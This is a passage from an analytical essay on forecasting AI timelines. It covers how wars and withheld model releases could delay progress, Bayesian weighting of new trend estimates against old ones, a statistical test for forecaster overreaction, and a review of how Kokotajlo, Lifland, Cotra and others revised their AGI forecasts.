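With $s$ between a third and a half, a three-year halt delays AI by 12 to 18 months and a ten-year halt delays it by 3.3 to 5 years. Karlin's guess of a five-year delay from a conventional war would therefore require about the longest halt that specialists consider plausible. A milestone only a year away when the halt began would arrive during the halt, 6 to 12 months late.

The true range is wider than this. A deep recession could cut research spending, while a government at war might seize existing chips and spend far more on military AI. Existing chips would wear out during a long halt, though the demand for old H100s suggests they would stay useful for years.

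The timing of the war matters as much as its length. Karlin cites a forecast of a 13% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, which is about 1.4% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, the chance that war starts before a milestone expected in mid-2028 is about 2%.

### When a company holds back a model

Companies also delay releases voluntarily. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The public waited about a month longer for a new model, but OpenAI's research may have lost less time than that, since its staff could keep working on the successor.

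A company can still use a model that it withholds. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts noted that Anthropic's engineers could use its best model, Mythos, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. Withholding a model also leaves more chips for research, because the company doesn't have to run it for millions of customers. But the company gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips, and it may move researchers from building the next model to fixing the current one.

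If a company withholds a model for a year but a rival releases an equal one after seven months, the public waits seven months. That wait may be longer than the recent gaps between US and Chinese models, because rivals can't distill a model they can't use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can delay rival models that nobody has trained yet, but can't prevent a Chinese laboratory from releasing one it has finished.

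Governments can also interrupt access. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Such an order could slow development directly if it also covers foreign researchers on the company's staff.

The dates when employees first use each new model would show whether withholding a release slowed a company down. METR used such dates in its assessment of Anthropic, but companies rarely publish them. Without them, outsiders can measure how long the public waited but can only guess at the effect on research.

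## Decide how far to move a forecast

Estimates of how an event changed the pace of AI progress are often based on a few months of data, while the trend they would replace may be based on several years. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Weighing a new estimate against the trend

Suppose a forecaster believes that the time horizon grows by 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A study of the latest models then estimates 3.3 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives an average in which each figure counts in proportion to one over its squared standard deviation:

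$$\frac{1.7/0.5^2 + 3.3/1.0^2}{1/0.5^2 + 1/1.0^2} = \frac{6.8 + 3.3}{5} \approx 2.0$$

She gives the old trend four times the weight of the new study, so her estimate of the doubling time falls from seven months to nearly six. The study alone would have put it at 3.6 months.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually due partly to luck, so the next one tends to be less extreme. If the forecaster's assumptions are right, a second study of the same size with fresh data should find about 2.0 doublings a year on average. Anyone who had accepted the first study's estimate would then think AI progress had slowed. The effect is stronger for studies that get attention because their results are surprising.

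The weights change quickly as data accumulate. If companies release models at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the period cuts the standard error from 1.0 to 0.35. If the estimate from the longer period is still 3.3 doublings a year, it gets two-thirds of the weight, and the combined estimate is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

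The 0.5 matters just as much, and it is partly a judgement about how much the pace of AI progress can vary. A forecaster who chose 1.0 would have given the first study half the weight and arrived at 2.5.

### When to drop the old trend

Averaging works badly after a structural break, because the old data then describe a process that has ended. Suppose the pace is either still 1.7 or has jumped to 3.3. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, guessed that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in software engineering happen about once in ten years. That suggests a prior of about 10% for a break in any given year. An estimate of 3.3 with standard error $\text{SE}$ favours the break by

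$$e^{(3.3-1.7)^2/(2\,\text{SE}^2)}$$

to 1. With a standard error of 1.0 this is 3.6 to 1, which raises the probability of a break from 10% to 29%. With twice as long a period it is 28,000 to 1. Errors in successive models tend to be correlated, though, and if that triples the variance, the ratio is only about 30 to 1. The probability of a break is then 77%. At that point the forecaster should mostly use the new trend, unless she knows that whatever caused the break is about to run out.

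In between, she should allow for both possibilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his forecasts from early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the two trends, and progress stayed on the faster one. Over two years, the slower trend of 1.7 doublings a year multiplies the time horizon by 11, and the faster trend of 3.3 multiplies it by 97. A forecast halfway between the two rates multiplies it by 32, which is wrong by a factor of about three whichever trend holds. Two forecasts with a probability for each would have been more useful.

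### A test for overreaction

Good forecasters change their minds often, but the changes should, on average, leave them more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that someone gives at time $t$ to an event, such as an automated coder arriving before 2030. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in $\pi_t$, and uncertainty as $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

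A rational forecaster can't expect her probability to go up, because if she did, she would raise it now. The same holds for going down, so the expected value of $\pi_{t+1}$ is $\pi_t$. It follows that

$$E\big[(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\big] = E[\pi_{t+1}^2] - \pi_t^2 = \pi_t(1-\pi_t) - E\big[\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first toss is tails, her probability drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

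A forecast that goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, up to 50% and back to 30% has moved by $4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$, and its uncertainty is 0.21 at both ends. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time she knows the answer. This forecast has moved about three-quarters of that amount without reducing its uncertainty.

That is suggestive, but the equality holds only on average, and a rational forecaster could follow this path by bad luck. At 30%, she might be waiting for news that will either rule the event out or raise her to 50%, with a 60% chance of the rise. At 50%, she might be waiting for news that will either confirm the event or return her to 30%, with a 71% chance of the return. Two such round trips in a row have an 18% chance. To reject rationality at the 5% level from a single path that starts at 30%, the simplest version of the test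 requires a movement of 4.2, or 105 swings of 20 points. That version is very cautious. Its cutoff for a path that starts at 50% is 5, while Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is probably about 1.31.

Pooling many forecasts makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Pooling would help less for AI timelines, because AI forecasters all react to the same few pieces of news.

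Another difficulty is that AI forecasters mostly publish dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't call any sequence of expected values too erratic to be rational unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. A rational forecaster's median date can even move predictably. If AI has a constant 10% chance each year of reaching a milestone, the median date is always about 6.6 years away. Each year without the milestone moves the median a year later, which the forecaster knows will probably happen. Anyone who wants to use the test should therefore record the probability that AI will reach the milestone by a fixed date.

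Forecasters can underreact as well as overreact. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A single disappointing model is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress, while two years of models on a faster trend are strong evidence.

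### The slowdown claims of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 many people concluded that pretraining had stalled, because hardly any public model since GPT-4, released in March 2023, seemed to have come from a much larger pretraining run. They were right about OpenAI, but AI progress as a whole was speeding up at the time. Pretraining was only one source of progress, so the stall was a poor guide to AI timelines.

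It may still have influenced forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Kokotajlo moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. His main reason was an argument about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work. He added that he probably found this argument convincing because of "events like the pretraining slowdown".

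When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its time horizon was only moderately above the old seven-month trend, and some people took this as a sign that the faster trend had ended. When METR later revised its tasks, GPT-5 fell on the faster trend, so part of the apparent slowdown came from the original tasks. Later models also stayed on the faster trend.

Even forecasters who trusted the trend predicted too little progress. In late 2025, Redwood Research gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive by early 2027, because this required much faster progress than the trend. Redwood expected models to reach 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. By Todd's account, models reached 3 hours at 80% in April. By November, the best public models were well past 16 hours at 50%, though on a different set of tasks.

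### How forecasters revised their dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have published an unusually complete record of their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
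| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the argument about benchmarks. Lifland: the team's forecasting model |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
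| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 |

By November 2026, both gave roughly even odds that AGI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later by about three and a half years during 2025, and then returned to roughly his original date.

Events account for only part of this. Lifland brought his forecast forward by a year because of a forecasting model, then pushed it back by two, partly because the model contained mistakes. He had allowed for errors from the start. The model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI slightly stronger than an automated coder, but he said 2030 in case the model was wrong. In August 2026 he thought his own date looked better than the model's. Three months later he expected AI to surpass human researchers,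 a harder milestone, in 2027.

Other forecasters revised in the same direction as them at around the same times. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, most people who revised their forecasts in 2023 and 2024 moved to earlier dates. In 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Because everyone was following the same news, these reversals are closer to one case of apparent overreaction than to many independent ones.

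The benchmark results of 2025 gave little reason to move forecasts to later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. They were also close on machine-learning research problems, somewhat too high on one programming benchmark and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. So people with short timelines saw about as much technical progress as they had expected, and more commercial success.

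Kokotajlo had a better reason than most to revise his forecast, because his scenario had predicted faster progress than was observed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

### The revision of November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo felt more confident because three methods of forecasting an automated coder gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. That month he also gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. On 10 November, he and his colleagues made one of their largest revisions yet, and the whole team now thought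 such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in their model. When they kept only the simulations that matched this figure of 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

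That treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose the model's median speed-up had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7. METR's evidence is consistent with a speed-up anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.6. Weighing the two on a logarithmic scale, as in the time horizon example, gives a speed-up of about 1.4.

Lifland and colleagues had reason to move their forecast further. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and it happens anyway, that is also evidence that the model is wrong and should get less weight. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of those relied on Anthropic's own data, so they would share any error in it. A forecaster who has seen only the redacted report might reasonably move their forecast part of the way and wait for evidence from a second company.

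### Why Cotra's forecast came out late

Cotra's 2020 report centred its forecast of transformative AI on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one input. Cotra expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices. However, she expected methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency tripled each year instead. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective computation.

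She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities she was forecasting.

The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but the data were the bigger problem. Multiplying effective computation by a trillion takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate, 18 years with the unadjusted 16-month halving time, and 12 years at the actual rate. Later research found that methods improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains. By 2020 AlexNet's task was easy, which is why researchers could measure progress on it. The best available data therefore came from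 an unrepresentative task.

Correcting the inputs changes the forecast a great deal. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When John Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, the date became 2030. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast, partly because her model used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress would have shown that it mattered more than the choice between most of her biological anchors.

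### Whose forecasts people hear

The forecasters people quote are not a random sample. In an older analysis, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts argued that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI research. In a collection of past predictions, the median date given by AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median given by other AI researchers. The AGI researchers might have known more, but AI Impacts thought selection explained at least part of the gap.

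A second filter determines which forecasts reach the public. AI Impacts (2015) pointed out that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, but the others may never mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books may find only the early ones. Public statements did give earlier dates than surveys, but by less than a decade.

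Newer evidence weakens the case for correcting experts' forecasts by pushing their dates later. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI had done so by autumn 2026.

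But the comparison has its own selection effect, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look skilled after a fast period. In Epoch AI's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of accuracy on distant milestones. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel's median date for AGI is still 2050.

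Selection also affects which of a forecaster's numbers people repeat. *AI 2027* was set in Kokotajlo's most likely year, but by the time it appeared his median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that the team kept the earlier year partly because "it would be annoying to change", and suggests reading the scenario as an unusually fast one. FutureSearch (2025), which helped with the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction, but made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with new medians or with output from a new model.

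Forecasts from before and after an event are comparable only if they come from the same people and use the same milestone, statistic and conditions. For example, since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as is technically feasible, but some of its earlier dates allowed for governments or companies slowing down.
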